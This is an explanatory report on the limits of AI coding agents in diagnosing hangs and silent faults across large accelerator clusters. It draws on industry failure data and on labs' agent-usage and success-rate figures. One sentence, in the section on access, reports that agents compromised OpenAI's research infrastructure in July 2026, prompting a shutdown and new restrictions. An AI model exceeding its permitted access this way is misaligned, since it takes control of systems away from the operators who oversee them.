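# Limits of AI coding agents on large distributed systems and machine-learning infrastructure

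## What the work consists of and what is claimed about coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. Companies that develop large AI models use coding agents on their own software, including the software that trains the next model. A common claim is that agents do well at writing kernels, running experiments and explaining large codebases, but struggle when a program spread over many accelerators goes wrong and each possible fix takes a long time to test. An accelerator is a chip used for machine-learning arithmetic, such as a GPU or a TPU, and a kernel is a small program that runs one operation on it.

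The first half of the claim has plenty of support, mostly from the companies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, relays Meta's account of KernelEvolve, a system in which language models write kernels for production use; Meta says it cut development time "from weeks to hours". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says the company's model Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified well. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they named fixing code errors and learning about the codebase as their most frequent uses of Claude, so the second half of the claim can hardly be about debugging in general.

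The second half of the claim is harder to establish. Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026), in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, report that one common failure of large training programs typically takes hours to days to debug, and sometimes weeks. But they are describing the work in general, and they recommend an agent for it. In Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench*, also from mid-2026, leading models failed at writing code for several GPUs, but they were not asked to find out why a running program had stopped. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, directly contradicts the claim. Colleagues there say that agents "excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure". Whether these accounts really conflict depends on the kind of trouble each describes, and understanding that takes some knowledge of how a large model is built.

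### One training step on four ranks

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Training feeds the model examples, measures its error on them and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient gives that direction and its steepness for each weight. A large model has too many weights and too much training data for one accelerator, so engineers run a job, meaning one training, evaluation or serving program, across many. The job consists of numbered processes called ranks, usually one per accelerator. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta in which the GPUs work in lockstep, often more than 100,000 of them for the most advanced models.

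Four ranks are enough to show the mechanism. In this example, the model has a single weight w and predicts wx for an input x. If the correct answer is y and the error is ½(wx − y)², the gradient is (wx − y)x. All four ranks start with w = 1, and each reads a different example, which is called data parallelism.

| Rank | Input x | Correct answer y | Prediction | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
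| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −3 |

Left alone, the ranks would now move their weights by different amounts and end up with four different models. To prevent this, they carry out a collective operation, a communication step that every rank in a group must join in the same order. Here they use an all-reduce. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* defines it as an operation in which each of k ranks contributes an array of numbers and receives the same array of sums. In the example, the array has one entry, and every rank receives −10. Each rank divides this by four, multiplies it by a step size such as 0.1, and subtracts the result from its current weight to get 1 − 0.1 × (−2.5) = 1.25. All four ranks now hold the same new weight, and the next step can begin. The job periodically writes its weights to storage as a checkpoint. If the job fails, engineers restart it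 from the last checkpoint and lose any work done since.

If rank 2 stalls while reading a file, ranks 0, 1 and 3 enter the all-reduce and wait. No process has crashed, but the job makes no progress, which engineers call a hang. After a set time, a watchdog in the training software aborts the job with an error that names the all-reduce. That error may well come from rank 0, which did not cause the delay. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a March 2026 article about a diagnostic tool for the PyTorch training framework, warns that the rank that first reports the timeout is rarely the one that caused it. The root cause, meaning the earliest fault that explains the failure, is rank 2's slow file read.

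The distance between the two can be much greater. Suppose that rank 2 hits a corrupt example, catches the error and moves on to its next example without joining the all-reduce. Its next all-reduce then pairs up with the one in which the others are still waiting. The sizes match, so training continues with rank 2 one step ahead. The mismatch stays hidden until rank 2 calls a different collective operation, perhaps just before a checkpoint, while the other three are still calling an all-reduce. NVIDIA requires all ranks to call an operation with the same count and data type, and lists hangs, crashes and corrupted data as possible results of breaking this rule. A hang at this point could come hours after the corrupt example. Liu and colleagues include locally handled exceptions like this one among the common causes, and they advise engineers to look for the earliest point at which the ranks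 diverged, regardless of where the job got stuck.

Some faults don't stop the job. If a mistake in the data code gives rank 2 the same example as rank 1, the gradients add up to −13 and all four ranks get the same new weight, 1.325. This is called a silent fault because it raises no error and shows only in wrong or worse results, which people may not notice.

Real jobs are more complicated than this because engineers split the model as well as the data. Tensor parallelism divides one large calculation among several ranks, pipeline parallelism gives successive layers of the model to different ranks, and expert parallelism spreads out sub-networks that each process part of the input. Si and colleagues describe jobs that combine such schemes across several data-centre buildings, where a message to a GPU in another building has 30 times the latency of one within the same rack. In a four-rank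 example, ranks 0 and 1 hold the two halves of one copy of the model, and ranks 2 and 3 hold the two halves of another. Rank 0 exchanges partial results with rank 1 during the step, then sums gradients with rank 2, which holds the same half. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* calls these subsets of ranks process groups. If rank 2 stalls, rank 3 waits for its partial results and rank 0 waits for its gradient. Rank 1 then waits for rank 3, which is healthy, so an engineer who looks only at rank 1 will suspect the wrong machine.

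### Four kinds of work that reports run together

Writing a kernel for one accelerator is the most self-contained of these tasks. There is usually a slower version to compare against, and a new kernel is good if it gives the same outputs in less time. The feedback loop (making a change, running it and learning whether it worked) can be very short. Clark describes such a loop in KernelEvolve, where models propose kernels, tools evaluate them, and the good ones go into a database that improves later prompts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, cautioned that its own trials of AI research tasks, which included kernel optimisation, had clearer goals and shorter feedback loops than real research engineering. The models in those trials date from 2024, but the caution applies to any test of this design.

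Distributed code also has to coordinate with other ranks, the parallel processes in the same job, and the programmer must decide how data travels between them. Together AI points out that the choices multiply because each way of splitting a model creates its own pattern of communication, and that the link between GPUs often limits speed. In its tests, the weaker models often produced code that would not compile, while the stronger ones frequently produced code that compiled but returned wrong results. Success on one GPU is a poor guide to success on several, because software on a single device has no communication between GPUs that could fail. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) gives the example of ColossalChat, which ran correctly on a single GPU but timed out in communication on several.

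Explaining an existing codebase does not require an accelerator. For example, the source files show under what conditions a training step can return early, and an agent can search many files quickly. Its explanation is harder to check than a kernel, which either passes or fails its tests.

Diagnosing a live job starts from a symptom whose cause may be in the code, the data, the network or a faulty chip. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, on the model of the US government's catalogue of occupations. It puts this work under "Run", together with the upkeep of clusters, and writing code under "Build". An agent's diagnosis depends heavily on debugging context, meaning the logs, traces, program state or code notes it receives in addition to a description of the symptom. To diagnose a hang, an agent needs records from all the ranks, lined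 up so that it can compare them.

These four kinds of work overlap. Diagnosis usually involves reading a lot of code, and Liu and colleagues see this as the agent's main advantage. They argue that fixed diagnostic programs can already list how the ranks differ, while an agent can read the source and work out why. Running an experiment may require any of the four. For a small model on one accelerator, it mostly involves writing code and reading results, but for a large model it can turn into a diagnosis halfway through.

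This makes OpenAI's remark about troubleshooting look less decisive. The company supports it with falling attendance at office hours where teams helped researchers with their experiments, and with fewer posts in an internal help channel. These declines suggest that researchers now get answers from agents that they used to get from colleagues. But OpenAI does not sort the questions by type, and a help channel probably gets many more questions about wrong settings and missing permissions than about hangs across thousands of ranks. The figures therefore don't show how well agents handle the harder problems.

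### What would count as a limit

To "struggle" can mean to fail more often. An agent struggles in this sense if it finds the root cause of most faults on one accelerator but of few faults across many accelerators. The comparison is fair only if the faults are otherwise similarly difficult, which is hard to ensure.

An agent may also succeed only with help, which a success rate alone doesn't show. OpenAI separately counts interventions, in which a person corrects or redirects the agent while it is working. Over half of the successful tasks in its 4–8 hour band needed at least one. Epoch AI's scale of automation, from 0 to 5, makes a similar distinction. At level 4, the AI system completes most of a task while a person supervises and corrects its course, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement.

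Agents can also be compared with engineers on cost. An agent that tries twenty fixes for a kernel occupies one accelerator for a short while. On a large job, each attempt could occupy thousands of accelerators, and a person who thinks longer and tests twice may be cheaper. Slow feedback hinders engineers too, and some are trying to remove it. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) presents RankLens, a tool that runs one rank of a distributed job on a single GPU and can feed it recorded results in place of messages from the absent ranks, so that ordinary debugging tools work on it. Where this succeeds, part of the difficulty came from having to run the whole job, not from the fault itself.

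The remaining possibility is that the agent cannot reach the system at all. This is a limit of access rather than ability, since an engineer without a login to the cluster would fare no better. In *Why AI Coding Agents Struggle to Help Infrastructure Engineers (Yet)*, the blogger zshao attributes the whole problem to lack of access, arguing that agents can write valid infrastructure code but cannot run it in the distributed setting where it has to work. The agent in AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* needs access to two codebases and the outputs of past jobs, and AMD recommends running it on a machine from which users log in to the cluster.

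Anthropic describes an incident that fits zshao's view well. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster, and Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag by changing one setting at a time. Without that access, it could only have guessed. But this is a single success chosen by the company that sells the model, and a crash that an agent can reproduce at will is easier to diagnose than an intermittent hang.

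Together AI's results suggest that more access does not fix every failure. The company put one model, Gemini 3 Pro, in a harness, the software that gives a model tools, feeds it results and limits its time and cost. The model could compile its code, run the tests, read the failures and try again. It corrected syntax errors, wrongly sized arrays and simple runtime bugs, but stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Together AI attributes the remaining failures largely to poor reasoning about how ranks coordinate and the order in which they communicate. For that model in that harness, this looks like a limit of ability. A cleaner test would give the same model the same fault twice, once with the access an engineer has and once without.

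Agents can also lose access even as they become more capable. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the container service it used for training and restored it with significant additional restrictions. An agent that fails to diagnose a job under such restrictions might be able to diagnose it with more access.

The evidence on both parts of the claim comes from failure records of training clusters, the laboratories' usage data, and surveys and interviews with their staff. It also comes from controlled tests of kernel writing and machine-learning experiments, benchmarks built from bugs in distributed systems, and case reports of agents working on large jobs. Models change within months, so a result means little without its date, the model tested and who measured it.

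## Why faults across many accelerators are slow to find

People also find distributed jobs hard to debug, and several companies have published records of how long it takes them. The largest set comes from ByteDance. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe ByteRobust, which monitors training jobs, removes machines it suspects and restarts the work. ByteRobust is a purpose-built diagnostic system that follows fixed rules, not a language-model agent, but an agent in its place would meet the same faults. Over three months ByteDance recorded these incidents across 778,135 jobs:

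| Class | Incidents | Commonest symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 39,687 | CUDA error (19,968), overloaded CPU (6,095), CPU out of memory (5,567) |
| Implicit failure | 6,096 | Hang (5,506), drop in speed (442), NaN value (148) |
| Manual restart | 9,582 | Engineers changing code or data |

CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. NaN, short for "not a number", is the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. The totals are sums of the itemised counts. The paper's introduction gives slightly lower totals for both kinds of failure.

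Explicit failures leave an error message or an exit code. ByteDance usually detected them in about a minute and located the fault within 2 to 15 minutes, so most failures in its clusters were found quickly. Most of the slow ones were implicit failures, which made up about one incident in nine. A hung job writes nothing to its logs until a timeout expires, which can take 30 or 60 minutes, and engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one such hang by hand. After ByteRobust located a fault, a successful restart averaged 93 seconds for a CUDA error and 71 minutes for a NaN.

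The same symptom can also have very different causes. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 21 of 26 hangs to infrastructure and 5 to the users' code, so an agent that could read only the source files would have been looking in the wrong place for most of the hangs. By contrast, 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses came from code.

ByteRobust handles hangs without needing to find the root cause. It collects a stack trace from every process, which lists the functions the process is currently inside. Healthy processes mostly have identical traces, so ByteRobust treats the largest matching groups as healthy and the remaining processes as suspect. It then looks for a parallel group that the suspect processes share, such as one pipeline, and removes every machine in that group.

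In one case, a job hung while evaluating the model. The traces pointed to a pipeline of six machines, ByteRobust replaced all six, and training resumed. Engineers then stress-tested the machines in the background for several days before they found the root cause, defective GPU cores in two of them. Wan and colleagues accept removing six or seven healthy machines to catch one or two bad ones, because the alternative is to leave about 10,000 GPUs idle. One job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its running time on productive training.

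Debugging here therefore means both getting the job running again and learning what went wrong, which can happen days apart. Sometimes nobody finds the cause. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, retrying resolved 22.7% of failures. In such cases, ByteRobust treats the fault as transient, and the job continues without anyone learning more about it.

### Finding the rank and finding the cause

*CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, for hangs and slowdowns in collective operations. When a collective operation completes correctly, the participating ranks show consistent patterns of sending and receiving, so the tool counts sends and receives on every rank and compares the counts.

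If a rank's operation counter has not moved, CCL-D identifies that rank as the source of the hang, because it never joined the operation. If every rank has joined and some are still making progress, CCL-D picks the ones making progress, because they must be running a different operation from the rest. If all of them are stuck, it treats faulty hardware as the likely cause and picks the rank with the fewest sends and receives. The second rule is counterintuitive, because the rank at fault looks healthy. It also covers the most common type of hang, since inconsistent operations made up 58.9% of the hangs that Ant Group saw in a year.

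CCL-D ran for a year on a cluster of 4,000 GPUs and located the affected rank of a hang within 6 minutes, including 5 minutes of waiting to confirm that the job had stopped. In the month before Ant Group introduced it, engineers needed an average of 47 hours to diagnose a hang and 74 hours to diagnose a slowdown. This comparison is limited evidence because it rests on four hangs and four slowdowns, and the faults differed between the two months. Gu and colleagues also report that about 32 hangs and slowdowns on a 1,000-GPU cluster took 70 hours to diagnose, or a little over two hours each. Average manual diagnosis times within this one company therefore ranged from about two hours to three days. Even the lower figure is more than twice the average of about 50 minutes for other interruptions on the 1,000-GPU cluster.

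ByteDance's second tool, *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives a more detailed view of a stuck operation. The communication library splits data into small chunks and sends them along several network paths. For each path, Mycroft counts how many chunks the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent and how many the receiver has confirmed. If the GPU has prepared more chunks than the card has sent, the problem is the network card or an unready receiver. If all three counts are equal and have stopped rising, the problem is more likely to be the GPU.

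In November and December 2024, Mycroft detected 13,221 interruptions and ran 1,253 root-cause analyses, of which 705 narrowed the problem to a single network path. In production, it detected 90% of anomalies within 15 seconds and identified the GPU at fault within 20 seconds in 60% of cases. Deng and colleagues can't say how often it identified the wrong GPU, because nobody can establish the true cause of every anomaly in a production cluster.

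The "root cause" these tools report is usually only the location of the fault. CCL-D identifies the affected rank and a probable cause, but its designers say they did not set out to identify the switch or router behind it. After Mycroft identifies a GPU, engineers often still need other tools or manual work to learn whether the hardware or the software failed. When ByteRobust reverts a code change, the team that wrote it has to find the mistake. Liu and colleagues propose using an agent to do this remaining work for communication timeouts.

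An agent could not read everything the tools record. A job on 10,000 GPUs produces about 3 terabytes of Mycroft traces a day, and ByteDance discards them after one day. A person or program has to pick out the few seconds and the few ranks that matter. Wan and colleagues criticize an earlier system that used a language model to read logs for lacking data from the running processes, where the evidence of a hang lies.

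### Why failures multiply with scale

Suppose accelerators fail independently, each at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, and any one failure stops the job. The chance that one accelerator survives t hours is e^(−λt). The chance that all N survive is that number raised to the Nth power, or e^(−Nλt). The mean time between failures is then 1/(Nλ), so a job on ten times as many accelerators runs, on average, a tenth as long before a failure stops it.

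The best-known count of failures comes from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model. According to Gu and colleagues, who cite that paper, the training run had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. Wan and colleagues give 2.78 hours for the same run, which would mean about 466 interruptions, so the two figures probably count different events. One failure every 3.1 hours across 16,384 GPUs works out to one in almost six years for each GPU, so failures were frequent because the run used so many GPUs, even though each one was quite reliable.

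One count of interruptions is enough to estimate λ but not to test the formula. A rough test is to compare accelerator-hours per interruption in several places, which should match if the rate is the same. The ByteDance rows below exclude manual restarts, include only incidents that ByteRobust resolved, and treat a month as 30 days.

| Cluster or job | Accelerators | Interruptions | Hours between them | Accelerator-hours per interruption |
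|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3, 54 days | 16,384 | 419 | 3.1 | 51,000 |
| ByteDance, dense model, 3 months | 9,600 | 155 | 13.9 | 134,000 |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model, 1 month | 9,600 | 94 | 7.7 | 74,000 |
| Ant Group, various jobs, 3 months | 1,000 | 91 | 24 | 24,000 |

The values in the last column vary by a factor of more than five, so no single rate fits. Even the two ByteDance jobs, which ran on the same number of GPUs, differ almost twofold. Wan and colleagues attribute the second job's extra trouble to its custom software, since a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks, needs optimisations that fewer people have tested. Gu and colleagues argue that failures grow faster than the number of accelerators because the system also becomes more complex. The table doesn't show this, but the hardware, jobs and counting methods differ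 too much to rule it out. The formula therefore gives little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 100,000 accelerators would fail about every 30 minutes. Si and colleagues confirm that Meta's jobs at this scale stop and restart often, and restarting is slow. NVIDIA's standard communication library took more than four minutes to connect 96,000 GPUs, and Meta's own version made start-up as much as 11 times faster.

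Meta also changed the all-reduce so that one failure no longer stops the whole training run. Each group of about 4,000 GPUs holds a complete copy of the model. When a machine fails, a coordinator drops its group, and the other groups continue with the gradients they have. Once engineers have replaced the machine, a full group rejoins. Like ByteRobust's evictions, this lets training continue while engineers look for the cause, but it doesn't help them find it.

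### What one attempt costs

In eight hours, an engineer or agent can run a 30-second test 960 times, but a 40-minute job only 12 times. In practice both numbers would be lower because of pauses between runs and time spent thinking or waiting for a free cluster.

Intermittent faults take much longer to find, because one clean run is weak evidence that a change has fixed them. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, nine runs in ten are clean even without a fix. The chance of n clean runs in a row after a change that did nothing is 0.9^n, which first falls below 5% at 29 runs. At 40 minutes each, 29 runs take more than 19 hours, or about 19,300 accelerator-hours on 1,000 accelerators. The same number of runs of a 30-second test on one accelerator takes under 15 minutes.

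The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the 10% failure rate is known, and that 40 minutes is long enough for the fault to appear. Rejecting a useless fix takes fewer runs than confirming a good one, but the fault still takes an average of ten runs, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to reappear. Running the tests in parallel would shorten the wait to 40 minutes, but it would require 29,000 accelerators and save no accelerator-hours.

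Unrelated failures also slow the search. At the Llama 3 rate, an unrelated failure has about a one-in-three chance of interrupting at least one of the 29 runs on 1,000 accelerators. On 100,000 accelerators, only about a quarter of 40-minute runs would finish without an interruption. Whoever is debugging has to decide whether each new failure is the old fault or a different one.

The diagnostic tools CCL-D and Mycroft are valuable because they extract more information from each failure. An engineer or agent then needs fewer runs to find the fault, though each run is no shorter.

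### Faults that raise no error

When a fault is silent, engineers may not be able to tell a failed run from a clean one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case from serving models to users, in which three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance. User reports began in early August, but Anthropic did not announce that it had identified the root causes until 12 September, in *Model output quality* (2025) on its status page.

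One bug misrouted requests according to context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's summary of InfoQ's account, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. The second bug was a wrong setting that corrupted output. The third was in XLA, a compiler that translates a model's code into instructions for Google's TPUs. It mistranslated approximate top-k, a step that quickly picks the highest-scoring candidates for the next piece of text. Engineers undid the mistranslation for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*.

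Even in the routing bug's worst hour, an engineer trying to reproduce it by hand would have needed 18 requests to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, assuming it affected requests at random. The faulty answer would have arrived without an error message and might have looked only mediocre. Because the three bugs overlapped, fixing one could leave users complaining about the other two, which would make a correct fix look like a failed one. An agent has no failing test to start from in such a case, so somebody must first decide that the answers are worse.

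In training, the all-reduce spreads one faulty GPU's wrong gradient to every rank, and engineers can't tell from the sum alone which contribution was wrong. Wan and colleagues add that neural networks tolerate small errors, so the damage may not show for some time. NVIDIA's diagnostic program caught only about 70% of hardware with such faults in ByteDance's clusters. In one case, a GPU miscalculated intermittently and only with certain types of data, and engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible.

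### Slow feedback in training the agents

Slow feedback may also hurt agents during training. *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) makes this argument for production engineering, the work of running live software services. It starts from how models learned to code through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A computer can compile each attempt at writing code, run the tests and assign the reward without a person, using little enough computing power to do so a million times.

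Beckett argues that operating a live system offers nothing comparable. The outcome of a change arrives slowly and depends on chance, and the same change may be right on a quiet day and disastrous during a partial outage. Human ratings don't solve the problem, because only the on-call engineers are fit to judge a sequence of actions lasting hours, and they are expensive and don't fully understand the system themselves. Companies also keep their records private because incident reports reveal weaknesses.

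Beckett's arithmetic about feedback also applies to accelerator clusters, though Beckett does not discuss them. Suppose that learning one kind of diagnosis takes 10,000 attempts. The attempts use 83 accelerator-hours in total if each takes 30 seconds on one accelerator, but 6.7 million if each takes 40 minutes on 1,000 accelerators. The larger figure is almost a third of the Llama 3 training run, and a company is unlikely to spend that much computing time teaching one skill.

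Faults are also hard to label. Deng and colleagues could not label Mycroft's 13,221 interruptions well enough even to measure their own error rate. ByteRobust produces a label of sorts when it reverts a code change and attributes the fault to that change if the job then runs. This is sound for a fault that appears in every run, but if the fault appears in only 10% of runs, the job would probably have run without the revert, and a model trained on that label would learn something false.

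Still, Beckett gives reasons to expect agents to be weak at such work but does not measure their performance. He also concedes that companies increasingly record incident calls and chat logs, which gives them private training data. The AI laboratories both run clusters and train agents, so they are better placed than most to use it.

### How far smaller tests help

Learning and debugging may not require the full cluster. Engineers can inject a fault into a small system, so that they already know the correct diagnosis, or reproduce a real fault on fewer machines. Beckett doubts that simulators can copy a live system's traffic and partial failures at a reasonable cost, but the cluster tools provide some evidence that simpler substitutes work.

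Deng and colleagues tested Mycroft by injecting seven types of fault on 32 GPUs, from a dead network card to a GPU short of power, and it found each within 13 seconds. Gu and colleagues checked CCL-D's accuracy on only 16 GPUs, then used it on jobs of up to 4,000 GPUs, where it diagnosed 28 cases in a month. They don't report how many of those diagnoses were wrong, but CCL-D's rules evidently remained useful on jobs far larger than the test. An agent could also train on injected faults, although neither team tried this.

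To find a faulty machine, ByteRobust runs a reduced version of the real job, with fewer layers and fewer copies of the model, but with each copy split across machines in the same way. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, it first runs the reduced job separately on six groups of four consecutive machines. If machine 13 is faulty, the group with 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. ByteRobust then regroups the machines by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six, and the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failed groups. Two rounds are enough for any number of machines, provided that no group has more machines than there are groups, only one machine is faulty, and the fault reappears in both rounds.

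That last condition is often the hardest to meet. Deng and colleagues describe a job in which all ranks stopped almost simultaneously because one GPU had become defective. No machine reported an error, and the usual tests found nothing. The fault reappeared only after engineers had trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on several machines for more than six hours. Using a small model greatly reduced the hardware needed but saved very little time, because the fault was rare and the engineers had to wait for it to recur. The stress tests after ByteDance's evaluation hang took days for much the same reason. A smaller reproduction reduces the number of accelerators needed for each test, but only sometimes the number of hours.

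Fault injection has a different weakness, because engineers can inject only the faults they know about. Mycroft's seven fault types came from ByteDance's own experience. In the month of manual diagnosis at Ant Group, the recorded cause of the slowdowns was "unknown", so engineers cannot build a training exercise that reproduces it.

Some faults also appear only at large scale. Si and colleagues found that with more than about 64,000 ranks, the queue of connections at start-up overflowed and the system silently dropped some of them. A test on 32,000 GPUs would have passed. Wan and colleagues also warn that code changes can introduce errors that small tests don't reveal. The reply to Beckett is therefore fairly strong for common hangs with known causes, and there seems to be no basic obstacle to training agents on them. The reply is much weaker for rare hardware faults, and it fails for faults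 that appear only at full scale.

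## What the laboratories' usage records show

ByteDance and Ant Group timed engineers and rule-based tools. OpenAI and Anthropic have published records of what happens when their own researchers hand work to coding agents, which is closer to this report's question. The records cover real work, with faults that nobody planted. But both companies sell the agents they are measuring and decide which figures to release.

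The figure that news reports repeated most measures how long agents run. According to OpenAI, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been below the people's. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and notes that it includes subagents, which other agents start. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours uses three agent-workdays. If running time includes waiting, one agent that watches a training run for 24 hours also uses three, and slow jobs would raise the figure.

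Use kept growing through the autumn. In October each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). September's figure of 3.1 uses a different unit, so the two can't be compared directly. Neither figure measures how well the agents did the work.

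### Where a hang would appear in the records

To see what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, using the taxonomy of AI research that Epoch AI published in June. Its six categories roughly follow a project from start to finish:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
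| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Epoch AI divides "Run" into three parts. Monitoring means watching jobs in progress, catching problems and getting the jobs running properly again. Hardware infrastructure operations means keeping large clusters healthy, busy and quick to recover. Inference reliability engineering is the equivalent work for the systems that serve models to users.

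Work on a single hang can therefore fall into several categories. An agent that notices the stalled job is monitoring a run, one that swaps out the bad machine is operating hardware, and one that repairs the data loader is writing code. A researcher who asks what the timeout message means is probably asking for technical help, which OpenAI also tracks. The categories don't distinguish a job on one accelerator from a job on ten thousand.

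In January 2026 the agents used most of their tokens on research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, and OpenAI singles out technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI's researchers were by then using agents to monitor runs as well as to write code, which suggests that the agents were of some use for monitoring. But tokens measure only the volume of text, and an agent that checks a healthy run every ten minutes makes 1,008 checks in a week without diagnosing anything.

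### Fewer questions for colleagues

OpenAI's statement that agents excel at troubleshooting is anecdotal, as the company acknowledges. OpenAI doesn't say how many colleagues reported this or what kinds of faults they meant. Researchers' behavior is better evidence. They posted less in the help channel and attended office hours less often, and one team stopped holding office hours.

The questions declined even as the number of experiments per active experimenter kept rising, reaching a record in August. More experiments should cause more problems, and the number of questions per experiment probably fell even faster than the number of questions. OpenAI reports that, to its knowledge, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. If agents had regularly given useless answers, many researchers would have come back to ask a person, so the decline counts against any broad claim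 that agents can't handle infrastructure problems.

OpenAI's post count is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about faults across many accelerators. Suppose a channel gets 100 posts a day, five of them about hangs in large jobs. If agents take over 60 of the other 95, traffic falls by 60% while engineers still handle all the hangs. OpenAI also counted only top-level posts, not replies, so a channel with fewer but harder questions would show less traffic even if engineers spent just as long answering them.

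There are other possible explanations for the fall in support traffic. The team that gave up its office hours put the time into improving its systems, and better systems produce fewer questions. Researchers may also have asked colleagues in private messages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* credits the agents with contributing to the fall, but OpenAI claims only that the decline "aligns with this broader shift".

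### Success by kind of task

In an update of 18 November 2026, OpenAI published success rates by task for the first time, counting only what agents finished on their own. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the figures for technical questions and for environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises or takes tests.

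| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The highest rate in the table is for an operations task and the lowest is for a coding task, the opposite of what we would expect if agents wrote code well but looked after running jobs badly. The 72% rate for technical questions also provides some quantitative support for the troubleshooting anecdote.

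A high success rate is easier to reach on monitoring tasks, however, because most of the time nothing is wrong. The published rate of 79% is compatible with very different success rates on real faults. Suppose one monitoring task in five involves a fault. If agents handle 95% of the uneventful tasks correctly, they handle only 15% of the faults correctly. If they handle 80% of the uneventful tasks correctly, they handle 75% of the faults.

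Task length also complicates the comparison. Checking on a run may take a few minutes, while writing code for a serving system can take days, and success falls steeply as tasks get longer. This could account for most of the gap between 79% and 25%. Launching a training run is perhaps the most informative row, since a large job involves settings, data paths and start-up on every rank, and agents succeeded about one time in three. But OpenAI's launches presumably include many small experiments, and a launch can fail for reasons unrelated to coordination between ranks.

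Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says the bottom row shows agents failing 75% of the time on inference code. That claim is too strong, because the 75% may include tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. OpenAI's September data suggest that this is common. People intervened in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks, so the total success rate for those tasks was more than double the unaided rate. If the same was true in March, when agents completed 13% of such tasks alone, they completed over 26% in total.

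An intervention is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have corrected a mistake, supplied a password, or changed their mind about what they wanted. Only a corrected mistake clearly shows a weakness of the agent. Supplying passwords could be common in infrastructure work, and it should be counted as a limit on the agent's access.

### How OpenAI scores a session

OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier to assess these tasks, rather than having a person check each one. The classifier is a model that examines a session, estimates how long the task would take a human and decides whether the agent succeeded. The September data leave out sessions whose outcome the classifier rated uncertain. They also leave out points on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This reduces noise, but it would also remove a rare kind of task if OpenAI plotted it separately.

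The September post does not give the share of uncertain sessions, which are left out of the success rate. If it were 20%, a reported rate of 86% could mean that anywhere from 69% to 89% of all sessions succeeded, depending on how the uncertain ones turned out. Diagnoses on large clusters are especially likely to be left out. At ByteDance, simply retrying a failed job sometimes fixed it, and when a session ends with the job running again for no known reason, there is no clear outcome to score.

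The classifier can also mistake a failure for a success. For example, an agent chasing an intermittent fault might change an irrelevant setting, the next run might happen to be clean, and the researcher might say thanks and close the session. A classifier that reads only that session will probably label it a success.

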